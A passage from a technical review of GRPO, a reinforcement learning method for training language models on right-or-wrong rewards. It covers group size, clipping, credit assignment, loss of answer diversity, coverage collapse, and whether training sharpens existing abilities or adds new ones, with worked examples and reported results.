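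A second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH once for each combination of group size and N. Groups of 64 did best at two of the three values of N, and groups of 128 did best at the other. All 18 accuracies were between 74.9% and 78.2%, and quadrupling N didn't raise the best accuracy, so random variation could easily explain the ranking of group sizes.

Gong and colleagues also found that the best size changes during training. The earlier derivation does not show this because it replaces each c with its largest value over all parameter settings. In the follow-up, the trainer therefore re-estimates c₃/c₁ about every 50 steps from a separate pilot sample.

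c₁ is hard to estimate because it is small relative to the noise. A naive estimate is too high by c₂/g + c₃/(g(g−1)), where g is the number of pilot answers per prompt. With the GSM8K ratios and g = 16, this bias is about 21 times c₁ itself, and the method would choose groups of about 5 instead of 18. Subtracting the bias can make the groups too large instead. When c₁ is tiny, the corrected estimate can be zero or negative almost half the time, and the rule then picks the largest group size allowed. Gong and colleagues instead add a margin for uncertainty to the estimated error of each candidate size, which discourages very large groups unless the evidence for them is strong. In their tests, this gave more accurate gradients than both other rules for 27 of 30 combinations of pilot sizes.

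The effect on the trained models is less certain. When Qwen3-8B was trained on the DAPO problems, the adaptive method averaged 45.1% over ten mathematics benchmarks. Fixed groups of 16, 32 and 64 averaged 44.2%, 41.4% and 44.5%, and 64 was the best fixed size. If error followed a smooth curve with one minimum, 32 couldn't score below both 16 and 64, so random differences between runs must be at least as large as the adaptive method's advantage. The results on GSM8K and three smaller tasks are more convincing because they average five runs, and the adaptive method generally scored highest on them. It added 7% to 10% to the training time.

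All of this concerns GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. When GRPO does divide, the group size G also changes the transform F, so choosing G to minimize noise also changes the objective.

### Rounds that stop short of the optimum

The iteration map T assumes that each round finds the exact maximum of its objective, which a few gradient steps on a neural network don't do. Mroueh proves that the success probability still ends near the fixed point if the errors from approximation, sampling and optimization remain small.

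Such a bound follows because two policies a total variation distance δ apart have success probabilities that differ by at most δ. Suppose each round adds to the distance between the trained policy and the one exact maximization would have produced, and these additions sum to at most δ over the whole run. If the success probability under exact maximization converges to p*, the trained policy's success probability ends within δ of p*.

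Nobody can verify this assumption directly, because the distance depends on the probabilities of all possible answers, but success rates can refute it. The difference between the trained model's success rate after a round and the value predicted by the map is a lower limit on the distance. In Mroueh's GSM8K experiment, the map predicts almost certain success after one round for a question with p_ref = 0.2. If the model's actual success rate is 0.4, δ is at least 0.6. The minimum final success rate that the bound guarantees is then no higher than about 0.4, so the bound is almost uninformative for that run.

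Adding up the errors from all rounds can also overstate the final error. Near an attracting fixed point, each round corrects part of the previous error. For p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, the map has a slope of 0.39 at its fixed point of 0.68. If every round misses its target by 0.01, the success rate stays within about 0.01/(1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.016 of the fixed point, although the errors add up to 1 after a hundred rounds. Near a repelling fixed point, small errors grow and can determine where training ends.

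When a run takes only one or two small steps per batch, the gradient results describe it better than the map does. Davis and Recht's theorem gives the expected direction of each step and doesn't assume that any round reaches its optimum.

### Clipping and repeated updates

In the idealized setting, clipping shortens each round but doesn't move the fixed points. Mroueh writes the clipped reward term for one prompt as

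$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1-p}{p}}\;\mathbb E\big[\min(\rho,1+\varepsilon)\,\mathbf 1_{\text{correct}}\big]-\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}}\;\mathbb E\big[\max(\rho,1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf 1_{\text{wrong}}\big],$$

where p is the old policy's success probability and the symbols **1** select correct and wrong answers. He then drops clipping for the rest of the analysis, but we can follow it through an example.

If p_ref = 0.2, β = 1, ε = 0.2 and training starts at the reference, clipping makes the first round end at a success probability of about 0.29 instead of 0.75. As the new success probability rises from 0.2, the slope of the reward term starts at 2.5. It drops to 0.5 at 0.24, where correct answers reach 1.2 times their old probability, and to zero at 0.36, where wrong answers fall to 0.8 times theirs. The round ends at about 0.29 because the slope of the reverse KL penalty reaches 0.5 there, matching the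 slope of the reward term.

At a fixed point the best new policy equals the old one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect nearby. Because each round's objective has only one peak, clipping can't create a better policy further away. But clipping also makes each round change the policy less, which can change which fixed point training reaches. With p_ref = 0.01 and β = 1, unclipped rounds overshoot the lowest fixed point, at about 0.15, and take the success rate to nearly 1. With clipping, the success rate rises by a fifth per round for about 15 rounds and then hovers near that fixed point.

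Clipping limits an answer's ratio less strictly in a real network than in the theory, because gradients from other answers act on the same parameters and can push the ratio past the clipping limit.

Repeated updates on one batch cause a separate error, because single-token ratios only partly correct for the samples coming from an older version of the policy. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows that the square of the resulting bias grows at most in proportion to (mη)², where m is the number of updates per batch and η is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts that bound to a quarter.

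The bound is useful for this trend but not for estimating magnitudes. It assumes that the policy's probabilities never fall below some minimum u, and the part due to the KL penalty contains a factor of 1/u³. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, some token must have a probability of 1/100,000 or less, so this factor is at least 10¹⁵.

The same paper proves that GRPO converges with the division, a KL penalty and several updates per batch, but without clipping. With right-or-wrong rewards, the parameters approach the set that maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p minus the penalty. The theorem holds G fixed and gives the penalty as the reverse KL, which conflicts with the earlier results that the arcsine is exact only as G grows and that the penalty is the forward KL.

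The theorem's conditions are demanding as well. Success probabilities must stay away from 0 and 1, but training without a penalty pushes them toward 1. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the gap between the current and the best achievable reward, for some fixed μ > 0. This prevents training from stalling far from the optimum.

Even the simplest policy meets this condition only with a tiny μ. Suppose a prompt has one correct and one wrong answer, and the model's only parameter is the log-odds of the correct one. At p = 0.01, the gradient of p is 0.0099 and the gap is 0.99, so μ can be at most about 0.00005. Under the theorem, the learning rate can shrink as 1/i over the updates, but it must start above 1/(2μ), which is about 10,000 here. The proof therefore shows that convergence is possible in principle, but only with a learning rate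 schedule that is impractical for real training.

According to the paper's survey, Pang and Jin (2025) bound the expected squared gradient of GRPO's penalized objective and propose a different probability ratio, while Yao and colleagues (2026) analyze GRPO as an off-policy method. A bound on the gradient can show that training has nearly stopped changing the model, but the model may still be far from the best policy.

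### One score for every token

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, emphasize that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A long answer contains thousands of tokens, each a separate choice. If the answer succeeds because of one good step in the middle, its opening phrases and filler words get as much credit as that step. Mishra et al. call this a failure of credit assignment, the task of working out which choices led to a result.

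A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an answer, whereas an outcome reward, such as a right-or-wrong grade, depends only on the final result. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller prove that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to training with a process reward model that estimates the value of steps by sampling.

One way to reconcile the two claims is to look at answers with the same beginning. When several answers in a group share a token and everything before it, they also share the gradient ∇log π for that token, so their advantages add up there. Suppose two of four answers begin with algebra and two with geometry, and the only correct answer is one of the algebra answers. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. The choice of algebra gets 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15 in total, and the choice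 of geometry gets −1.15. After the two algebra answers diverge, the tokens in each are weighted by that answer's own advantage.

Every token in the wrong algebra answer thus has a negative advantage, but the net effect across the group is still to reinforce its opening. The opening's average advantage is 0.58, which is the success rate of its continuations (1/2) minus the group's success rate (1/4), divided by the standard deviation (0.433). This average is a process reward estimated by sampling. If all four answers begin with the same phrase, their advantages add up to zero, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages the phrase. Steps shared by different sets of answers can therefore receive different net credit, even though every token within an answer gets the same advantage.

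These sums hold when each answer has equal weight and all ratios are 1. *DeepSeekMath* divides by answer length, so answers of different lengths get different weights. Clipping also upsets the balance between positive and negative contributions later in a batch. Once the ratio of a phrase shared by all the answers exceeds 1 + ε, clipping removes the positive contributions but keeps the negative ones, so the phrase becomes less likely again. Below 1 − ε, clipping removes the negative contributions instead, and the phrase becomes more likely again.

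Long answers may share only a short beginning. If two answers agree on each next token 90% of the time, they share nine tokens on average before they diverge. Beginnings that express the same idea in different words don't count as shared, although a network may still respond similarly to both. For most of a 1,000-token solution, GRPO's process scores would then be based on a single answer, and Mishra and colleagues' description would apply.

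But even there, uniform credit adds noise to the updates without biasing them. A filler word that doesn't affect the result appears about as often in correct answers as in wrong ones, so the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out over many groups. A step that makes success more likely appears more often in correct answers, so on balance the updates raise its probability. Davis and Recht's theorem already includes this effect, because the gradient of p weights each token by its real influence on success.

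The same point weakens another claim in Mishra and colleagues, that GRPO becomes more biased over long interactions with a reward at every turn. GRPO credits each turn with the total reward, including rewards from earlier turns. But those earlier rewards don't depend on the current choice, so their contribution to the gradient averages to zero, by the same argument the paper uses to justify subtracting a baseline. They do add noise, which grows with the number of turns.

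Mishra and colleagues measured how varied the answers' gradients were while training a Nemotron model with 4 billion parameters on GSM8K, using groups of two, four and eight answers. Every 50 steps, they collected each answer's contribution to the gradient of selected layers and calculated the effective rank, which is roughly the number of distinct directions among the contributions. It was about 2 for all three group sizes. They conclude that larger groups add little new information, although the model did learn faster with larger groups.

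This result is uninformative for groups of two, because two contributions can't have a rank above 2. For larger groups, the paper attributes the low rank to the advantages adding up to zero and to similarities between answers, though it offers the second explanation only as a hypothesis. Advantages that add up to zero can't explain the low rank alone, because eight independent gradients can remain independent after being multiplied by such weights. Unequal advantages are another possible cause. If eight gradients were equally long and mutually perpendicular, a group with four correct answers would have an effective rank of 8, but a group with one correct answer would have only 3.5, because that answer would have a much larger weight than any other. Measuring the effective rank separately for each number of correct answers could distinguish these explanations.

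Sullivan and Koller conclude from their equivalence that GRPO's objective handles unevenly distributed steps badly, which can hinder both the search for new solutions and the use of known ones. The algebra example shows one way such an imbalance could arise, since a shared step's total push is proportional to the number of answers that pass through it. Sullivan and Koller's modified version, λ-GRPO, outperformed standard GRPO on reasoning tasks and reached its peak sooner, with almost no additional training time.

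## Which of the correct answers does GRPO favour?

Many problems have more than one correct answer, such as different proofs of a theorem or different programs that pass the same tests. The success probability p is the total probability of all correct answers, so two policies with the same p can differ greatly in how varied their correct answers are. At its fixed points, GRPO keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference policy. In practice, however, training approaches those points through small gradient steps on finite samples, which tend to favour answers that are already common.

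### Proportions at the fixed points

With right-or-wrong rewards, all correct answers to a prompt have the same reward and the same expected advantage. RLHF's solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, while the factor in GRPO's stationary policy depends only on its expected advantage. So under either method, the probabilities of all correct answers grow by the same factor. For example, if the only two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and training raises the success probability from 0.3 to 0.9, they end at 0.6 and 0.3.

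Without a penalty, the objective does not favour any correct answer over another. F(p) is largest whenever the policy puts all its probability on correct answers, whether on one of them or a thousand. How much variety remains therefore depends on the path that training takes.

The objective itself can reduce variety when answers differ in expected reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proved this for strategies with different success rates. A better optimizer or larger groups wouldn't prevent this loss of variety, but the proof doesn't apply to two answers that are both always correct.

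### Gradient ascent favors common answers

Consider a softmax policy over a finite list of answers. It gives answer i a score z_i, called a logit, and a probability π_i proportional to e^(z_i). Raising the logit of a correct answer increases p at a rate of π_i(1−p). Gradient ascent on F(p) therefore raises that logit at a rate of F′(p)(1−p)π_i, and for two correct answers i and j

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=F'(p)\,(1-p)\,(\pi_i-\pi_j),$$

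where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The likelier answer pulls ahead because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. With correct answers at 0.2 and 0.1 and GRPO's large-group F, the rate is 2.18 × 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.15.

An exact step of mirror descent instead maximizes the expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. This adds the same amount to the logit of every correct answer, so the ratios between their probabilities don't change. The table compares gradient ascent and mirror descent from the same starting point. The result of gradient ascent also depends on whether the remaining probability of 0.7 belongs to one wrong answer or is spread over a very large number of rare ones.

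| Success probability | Mirror descent | Gradient ascent, one wrong answer | Gradient ascent, many wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.44 and 0.16 | 0.51 and 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.75 and 0.15 | 0.87 and 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 and 0.33 | 0.92 and 0.07 | 0.987 and 0.003 |

In the last column, the second answer becomes much rarer than at the start, although it is correct and GRPO rewards it every time it appears. We can see why from the weights w = e^z. The two logits rise at rates proportional to π₁ and π₂, which keeps 1/w₂ − 1/w₁ constant. If the weights start equal to the probabilities, this difference is 10 − 5 = 5, so the second weight can never exceed 1/5, twice its starting value, while the first can grow without limit.

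F′(p) scales every logit's rate of change by the same factor, so it cancels out of this calculation. On a single prompt with separate logits and no penalty, the choice of F affects only how fast the policy moves along its path. Training on plain accuracy, GRPO's arcsine or log p therefore produces the same mixture of answers at a given p.

A KL penalty eventually reverses the drift, but slowly. GRPO's penalty changes each logit at a rate of β(π_ref,i − π_i), and the policy stops changing only when its correct answers are back in the reference's proportions. With β = 0.04, once the first answer has almost all the probability, the penalty lowers the log-ratio at a rate of about 0.036, roughly a quarter of its initial growth rate. The net change is slower because the reward term still raises the log-ratio.

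### Rare proofs in a theorem prover

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, observed this kind of favoritism in a language model. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step, using 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the attempts by probability under the starting model and checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. GRPO often raised the probability of the likeliest correct proofs but almost never raised that of the least likely, a pattern they call rank bias.

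They attribute the bias toward common proofs to the optimizer, because GRPO's objective doesn't itself favor them. It gives equal credit for the same increase in probability ratio, which takes less added probability for a rare proof than for a common one. The softmax formula supports them in part, since gradient ascent on a neutral objective does favor common answers. But the measurement covers only proofs that the model sampled, so infrequent sampling can't fully explain why the rare ones among them lost probability. In a network, a common proof may also benefit from updates to other proofs that share its steps. And any process that concentrates the model's output would make likely texts more likely and unlikely ones less likely. The measurement is therefore stronger evidence that the bias exists than that the optimizer causes it.

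One remedy, the unlikeliness reward, reduces a correct proof's reward by up to 25%, with the largest reduction for the likeliest attempt in the group. Suppose that two of four attempts are correct, the likeliest and the least likely. Their rewards become 0.75 and 0.94, and their advantages change from 1.00 each to 0.77 and 1.21. With this reward, an update can make a correct proof less likely, although He and colleagues state that correctness still decides whether an attempt becomes more or less likely. In a group of 32 whose only wrong attempt is the least likely one, the mean reward is about 0.84, so the likeliest correct proof, which gets 0.75, has a negative advantage.

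The other remedy is to make several passes over each batch. The first pass pushes likely proofs past the clipping limit. They then stop contributing to the gradient, so later passes train on the rest. If this continued until both correct answers in the earlier example reached the limit of 1.2 times their old probability, they would go from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.24 and 0.12. Clipping would then have raised both by the same factor, as mirror descent does. However, each extra pass added about 70 seconds to a step that took about 190, and training became unstable with four passes.

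The number of theorems solved during training allows a rough comparison of the methods. The untrained model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each, and the model training with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860. Adding a second pass raised this to 8,008, adding the unlikeliness reward raised it to 8,023, and adding both raised it to 8,065. These three versions also used a β of 0.10 instead of 0.02, so the two changes don't account for all of the improvement. In a separate run, the larger β alone stopped GRPO from losing accuracy at large numbers of attempts but did not substantially improve on the starting model.

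### Coverage collapse

When rewards are graded, favoring common answers can make the best answer very unlikely. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this coverage collapse. It defines coverage as the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of giving a best answer. This is the expected number of samples needed to find one, so lower values are better.

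The example has a single prompt. The best answer has reward 1 and starts with probability 1/6. A second answer has reward 1 − 3ε, where ε is a small number, and starts with probability 1/3. At least 1/ε worthless answers share the remaining half of the probability. REINFORCE takes exact gradient steps, with or without a reverse KL penalty toward the starting model. As probability leaves the worthless answers, most of it goes to the second answer, which is more common than the best one and almost as good. Expected reward rises throughout this phase, while the best answer becomes rarer. The best answer also becomes harder to recover, because its gradient is scaled by its own probability.

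The theorem says that if training is to get within ε of the maximum reward and stay there, coverage must first grow from 6 to at least

$$\tfrac17\,e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)} .$$

The number of steps needed grows at least as fast for any choice of β. A policy can get within ε of the maximum only if β is below about 2.2ε, and a penalty that weak doesn't noticeably pull the policy back until the best answer is already very rare.

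For ε = 0.0001, the expected number of samples needed to find the best answer grows to more than ten billion. But the second answer's reward is then 0.9997, so the collapse barely lowers the reward. At ε = 0.01 the formula gives less than 2, so it doesn't guarantee a collapse. The theorem proves that a good starting model doesn't ensure fast convergence, but the exponential slowdown it describes appears only when training must separate answers of nearly equal quality.

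The failure comes from maximizing the objective by gradient steps in the logits. The objective's maximum puts most of the probability on the best answer, and exact mirror descent on the same rewards never makes that answer less likely. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the failure as intrinsic to the reinforcement learning objective, because it occurs with exact gradients and separate logits, which rules out sampling noise and interference between prompts.

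The theorem doesn't carry over directly to GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. On a single prompt with separate logits, small exact steps from the reference never lower F(p) − β KL. The KL starts at zero and can't become negative, so p, the total probability of correct answers, never falls below p_ref, though individual correct answers can still become rare, as in the table. When prompts share a network, this argument applies only to the average of F(p) across prompts, so success on a particular prompt can fall.

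GRPO's penalty also differs from the reverse KL in the theorem. The reverse KL's pull on an answer's logit is proportional to the answer's probability, so it fades as the answer becomes rare. GRPO's pull of β(π_ref,i − π_i) doesn't fade, and with exact gradients it would restore a lost answer's probability much sooner. In a real run, though, the penalty exerts this pull only when the model samples that answer.

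### Resetting the reference

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to reset the reference to the latest policy before each round. If every round finds the exact maximum, this is mirror descent on the expected reward. After t rounds the policy is proportional to π_base e^(tr/β), where π_base is the starting model, and its expected reward is within

$$\frac{\beta\log C_{\text{base}}}{t}$$

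of the maximum, where C_base is the starting model's coverage. With a coverage of 6 and β = 1, 180 rounds are enough to get within 0.01. The penalty can stay strong because each round has to improve the policy only a little.

The main theorem allows each round to be inexact. For T rounds, it requires each new policy to be within a KL divergence of 1/(64 C_base T² log(eT)) of the exact maximum. The final reward is then within β log(2C_base)/T of the best possible. On most prompts, every policy in the sequence also gives best answers at least half as often as the starting model did. With a coverage C_base of 6 and 100 rounds, "most" means at least 79% of prompts, and the permitted divergence is about 5×10⁻⁸. This condition is so strict that the theorem is more useful for designing an algorithm than for working out how accurate each round has to be in practice.

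Huang and colleagues also prove that ordinary gradient steps can meet the condition efficiently when the model only adjusts weights on fixed features and the reward is linear in those features. The number of steps then grows roughly as C_base/ε³ instead of exponentially. They note that common training recipes take only one to four gradient steps per round, and that many omit the penalty.

The numerical test used a milder version of the example, with rewards of 1 and 0.8, starting probabilities of 1/16 and 1/3, and 100 worthless answers. With a fixed reference and β ≈ 0.042, close to *DeepSeekMath*'s 0.04, REINFORCE needed 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99. With β ≈ 1.28 and the reference reset every 100 steps, it needed 2,911 steps, and with a reset every 10 steps it needed 520. The 10-step schedule reached this reward despite solving each round less accurately, which suggests that the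 theorem's accuracy condition is stricter than necessary. The test used exact gradients over 102 possible answers rather than a language model.

Resets preserve access to the best answers but not variety in general. Under exact mirror descent with β = 1, the probability of an answer with reward 1 relative to one with reward 0.9 grows by a factor of e^0.1 per round, or about 22,000 over 100 rounds. Only answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities.

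### Correct answers that the group misses

In *F-GRPO* (2026), Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues look for the cause in sampling. A group with both correct and wrong answers can still miss a particular correct answer, and the update then shifts probability toward the correct answers it does contain. If the missed answer has probability τ and the total success probability is p, this happens with probability

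$$(1-\tau)^G-(p-\tau)^G-(1-p)^G .$$

The first term is the chance that the group misses the answer, and the other two remove the groups that are all correct or all wrong. The table applies the formula to a prompt with p = 0.3.

| Probability of the missed answer | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 41% | 37% | 18% | 3% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 41% | 71% | 87% | 85% | 72% | 28% |

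The risk is greatest at intermediate group sizes, which most training uses, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the answer.

When a group misses a correct answer, the update can make that answer less likely. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and thousands of wrong answers share the remaining 0.7. A group of eight contains the first correct answer twice, the second not at all, and six wrong answers. Each correct sample has an advantage of 1.73, so with a learning rate of 1, the first answer's logit rises by 2 × 1.73/8 = 0.43. After rescaling, the first answer has a probability of 0.28 and the second 0.09. The total probability of success has risen from 0.30 to 0.37, but the next group is more likely to miss the second answer too.

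Plyusov and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified model of the update, where a positive average reward also directly lowers the logits of unsampled answers. But GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so if each answer has its own logit, an unsampled answer's logit doesn't change. Its probability falls only because other answers gain probability, and it can even rise if one common wrong answer loses enough.

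The update averaged over all possible groups is still F′(p)∇p, so sampling doesn't bias the expected direction, but it does add random differences that later steps amplify. Two correct answers with equal probabilities would stay equal under exact gradients, but with finite groups one gets ahead by chance, and gradient ascent then favors it.

*CoRPO* (2025) cites a finding that also suggests noise matters. Zhu and colleagues found that training only on wrong answers, by making them less likely, improved pass@k at every k, whereas training only on correct answers reduced diversity. With fixed weights of −1 for wrong answers or +1 for correct ones, both methods have the expected gradient ∇p, because the difference in weight between a correct and a wrong answer is 1 in each. With small enough steps and exact averages, they would be the same algorithm. The difference in results must therefore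 come from larger steps or sampling noise, possibly because reinforcing correct answers concentrates each update on the few that were sampled in the group.

Plyusov and colleagues tested their account in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. Total success rose at every group size. The model kept most of its original correct answers when groups were small or very large, but concentrated on a few when they were intermediate in size.

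They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with different group sizes. The last column of the table shows how much the negative log-likelihood rose for a fixed set of correct answers that the starting model rarely gave. A larger rise means the probability of these answers fell further.

| Group size | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 | Rise for rare correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
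| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

The pattern fits the prediction, with the greatest loss at groups of 8 and 16. The good result for groups of 2 is weaker evidence that variety was preserved, because that model also improved least at pass@1 and may have changed less. The recovery at groups of 32 is stronger evidence, because pass@1 was highest there.

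### Holding back on solved prompts

Larger groups require more compute, so Plyusov and colleagues keep the group size and multiply every advantage by (1 − p̂)^γ, where p̂ is the fraction of correct answers in the group. This focal weight shrinks the updates on prompts that the model already solves often. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyzed the case γ = 1. The setting γ = 0.5 worked best in seven of nine cases. With it, the slope for large groups becomes 1/√p and the objective becomes F(p) = 2√p.

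With groups of eight, the focal weight raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the same as ordinary GRPO with groups of 32. Pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 38.6%. Across three models and three GRPO-like algorithms, the weight improved average pass@256 in all nine combinations, by a mean of 3.9 percentage points, and never lowered average pass@1 in mathematics. The trained model's correct solutions were also more varied, according to both a numerical measure of text similarity and another language model.

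The focal weight also makes updates smaller on average, which explains most of its gain in mathematics but not most of its gain on other tests. In a control experiment, ordinary GRPO with a learning rate lowered to match raised pass@256 in mathematics to 69.2%, which is 5.1 of the 6.2 points gained with the focal weight. On tests outside mathematics, the lower learning rate accounted for only 2.0 of 7.4 points.

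This fits the result that F doesn't change the route on a single prompt. At a given success probability, the focal weight doesn't change the expected proportions of correct answers. But it can stop easy prompts earlier on that route, before one answer dominates, and leave more of the update for hard prompts.

Other remedies did as well or better on some measures. In the same comparison, adding a KL penalty gave a pass@256 of 72.0% and a pass@1 of 37.2%, and a method called differential smoothing gave 73.8% and 37.7%. The unlikeliness reward gave 69.1% and 37.1%, about the same pass@256 as the lower learning rate.

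Losing some of a prompt's correct answers can't by itself lower pass@k on that prompt, because pass@k depends only on p, the total probability of a correct answer. Plyusov and colleagues tested GRPO on mazes in which only the shortest path counted as correct, so each maze had one correct answer. Ordinary GRPO still lost pass@k early in training, because it was losing the ability to solve some mazes at all. For group sizes from 4 to 128, its final pass@256 was between 67.3% and 76.9%, compared with 75.9% to 96.5% for the focal weight with γ = 0.5.

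## Does GRPO sharpen existing abilities or add new ones?

Researchers distinguish two possible effects of reinforcement learning. Sharpening makes good answers more likely when the starting model already produces them at a practical rate. Expansion lets the model solve problems that the starting model doesn't solve within any practical number of samples. The theorems about GRPO allow for both. On standard mathematics and programming tests, most of the measured gain is sharpening, while the clearest cases of expansion come from tasks that combine simpler skills.

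### What the theorems allow

In Mroueh's theory, GRPO can make progress on any prompt unless p_ref is exactly 0. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model's softmax gives every token some probability, so p_ref never strictly reaches zero. The practical limit is how rarely the model samples a correct answer, because without one the reward term has nothing to reinforce.

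Common sampling settings can also turn a small probability into zero. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the study at the center of this debate, used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose only two tokens are plausible at some step, and the software applies the temperature first, as is usual. The model can still choose the less likely token if its probability before the temperature is applied is 15%, but not if it is 10%. Training that makes a model more confident can therefore prevent it from producing some answers in a test, although the softmax still gives them positive probability.

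The theorems also imply that training should raise pass@k on every prompt whose p_ref lies strictly between 0 and 1, because 1 − (1−p)^k rises with p for every k. So if a trained model has a lower pass@k than its starting model at large k, the idealized objective for a single prompt can't be the cause.

One possible cause is interference between prompts, because they share the network's parameters. For example, training might raise the success probability on one prompt from 0.3 to 0.9 and lower it on another from 0.02 to 0.001.

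| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability, first prompt | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Success probability, second prompt | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The starting model overtakes the trained one at k = 7. The trained model would still solve the second prompt 98% of the time with 4,096 samples.

This trade raises GRPO's objective, the sum of 2 arcsin √p over the two prompts, from 1.44 to 2.56, and it also raises average accuracy. An algorithm that maximized log p would avoid the trade, because the sum of log p falls from −5.12 to −7.01. If p on the second prompt drops from 0.02 to zero, the arcsine objective loses only 0.28 on that prompt, whereas log p has no lower limit. Interference can therefore reduce pass@k at large k even with exact gradients. Finite groups and the optimizer's bias toward common answers can reduce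 it further.

### Sharpening toward likely answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) formally define sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They ask how a model could improve by judging its own answers, without outside feedback. Such training can't add information, but it can make existing information easier to use. In their definition, a sharpened model gives the answers with the highest self-reward, a score computed from the starting model alone. The simplest self-reward is the logarithm of the whole answer's probability under the starting model.

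This approach can help because scoring an answer is easier than finding the best one. A model can compute the probability of a given answer directly, but finding its most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model.

If a trainer maximizes this self-reward with the usual reverse KL penalty, the solution is

$$\pi(o|q)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(o|q)\,e^{\log\pi_{\text{base}}(o|q)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{base}}(o|q)^{\,1+1/\beta},$$

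where π_base is the starting model. Each probability is raised to a power and the results are rescaled. GRPO's fixed points instead multiply every correct answer's probability by one factor and every wrong answer's by another, smaller factor. The table compares the two for a prompt on which the likeliest answer is wrong, with β = 1/3 for sharpening and GRPO's success probability close to 1.

| Answer | Starting model | Sharpened by likelihood | GRPO |
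|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Correct, more common | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Correct, less common | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

When the model's most likely answer is wrong, sharpening by likelihood reinforces the mistake, while GRPO corrects it. The two methods agree more closely when the most likely answer is correct. In that case, gradient steps bring GRPO's result even closer to the sharpened one because they favor common answers.

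Huang and colleagues tested how often likely answers are correct, using seven models on six tasks. They drew 50 answers and kept the likeliest, which often beat greedy decoding, where the model always takes the likeliest next token. For one small model, Phi3.5-Mini, correct answers to MATH problems had noticeably higher probabilities than wrong ones.

Later, *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) used this kind of sharpening to imitate the results of reinforcement learning without training. The method samples answers from the starting model's distribution raised to a power, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes changes to an answer and accepts or rejects them. Its accuracy with a single final answer was about equal to that of a leading reinforcement learning algorithm, and sometimes better.

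*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, explains that lowering the temperature sharpens each token separately, whereas the power distribution sharpens whole answers, so their effects differ. Suppose a model begins with A 60% of the time and then chooses equally among ten continuations. The other 40% of the time, it begins with B and always continues in the same way. Squaring each token's probability makes it start with A 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers makes it start with B 82% of the time, because B's single answer has a probability of 40%, while each of A's ten answers has a probability of only 6%.

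The original sampler is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes one that is 7 to 40 times faster. The faster sampler matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

These results show that the starting model's probabilities contain much of the information needed for higher accuracy. GRPO may still have a different effect from power sampling, because two methods can reach the same score by solving different problems. Power sampling never checks whether an answer is correct, so it should do worst on problems where the model is confidently wrong.

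In their later theory of coverage collapse, Huang and colleagues note that "sharpening" can also refer more loosely to any narrowing of a model's distribution, including one that makes the best answers rarer. Most experiments that compare trained models with their starting models use pass@k as evidence of sharpening and don't measure likelihood.

### When the starting model overtakes the trained one

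According to Yue and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath* had already reported a similar pass@k trend for one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks.

Yue and colleagues then tested it widely. Their main mathematics comparison used publicly released models trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, starting from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew to between 128 and 1,024. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. They found the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning.

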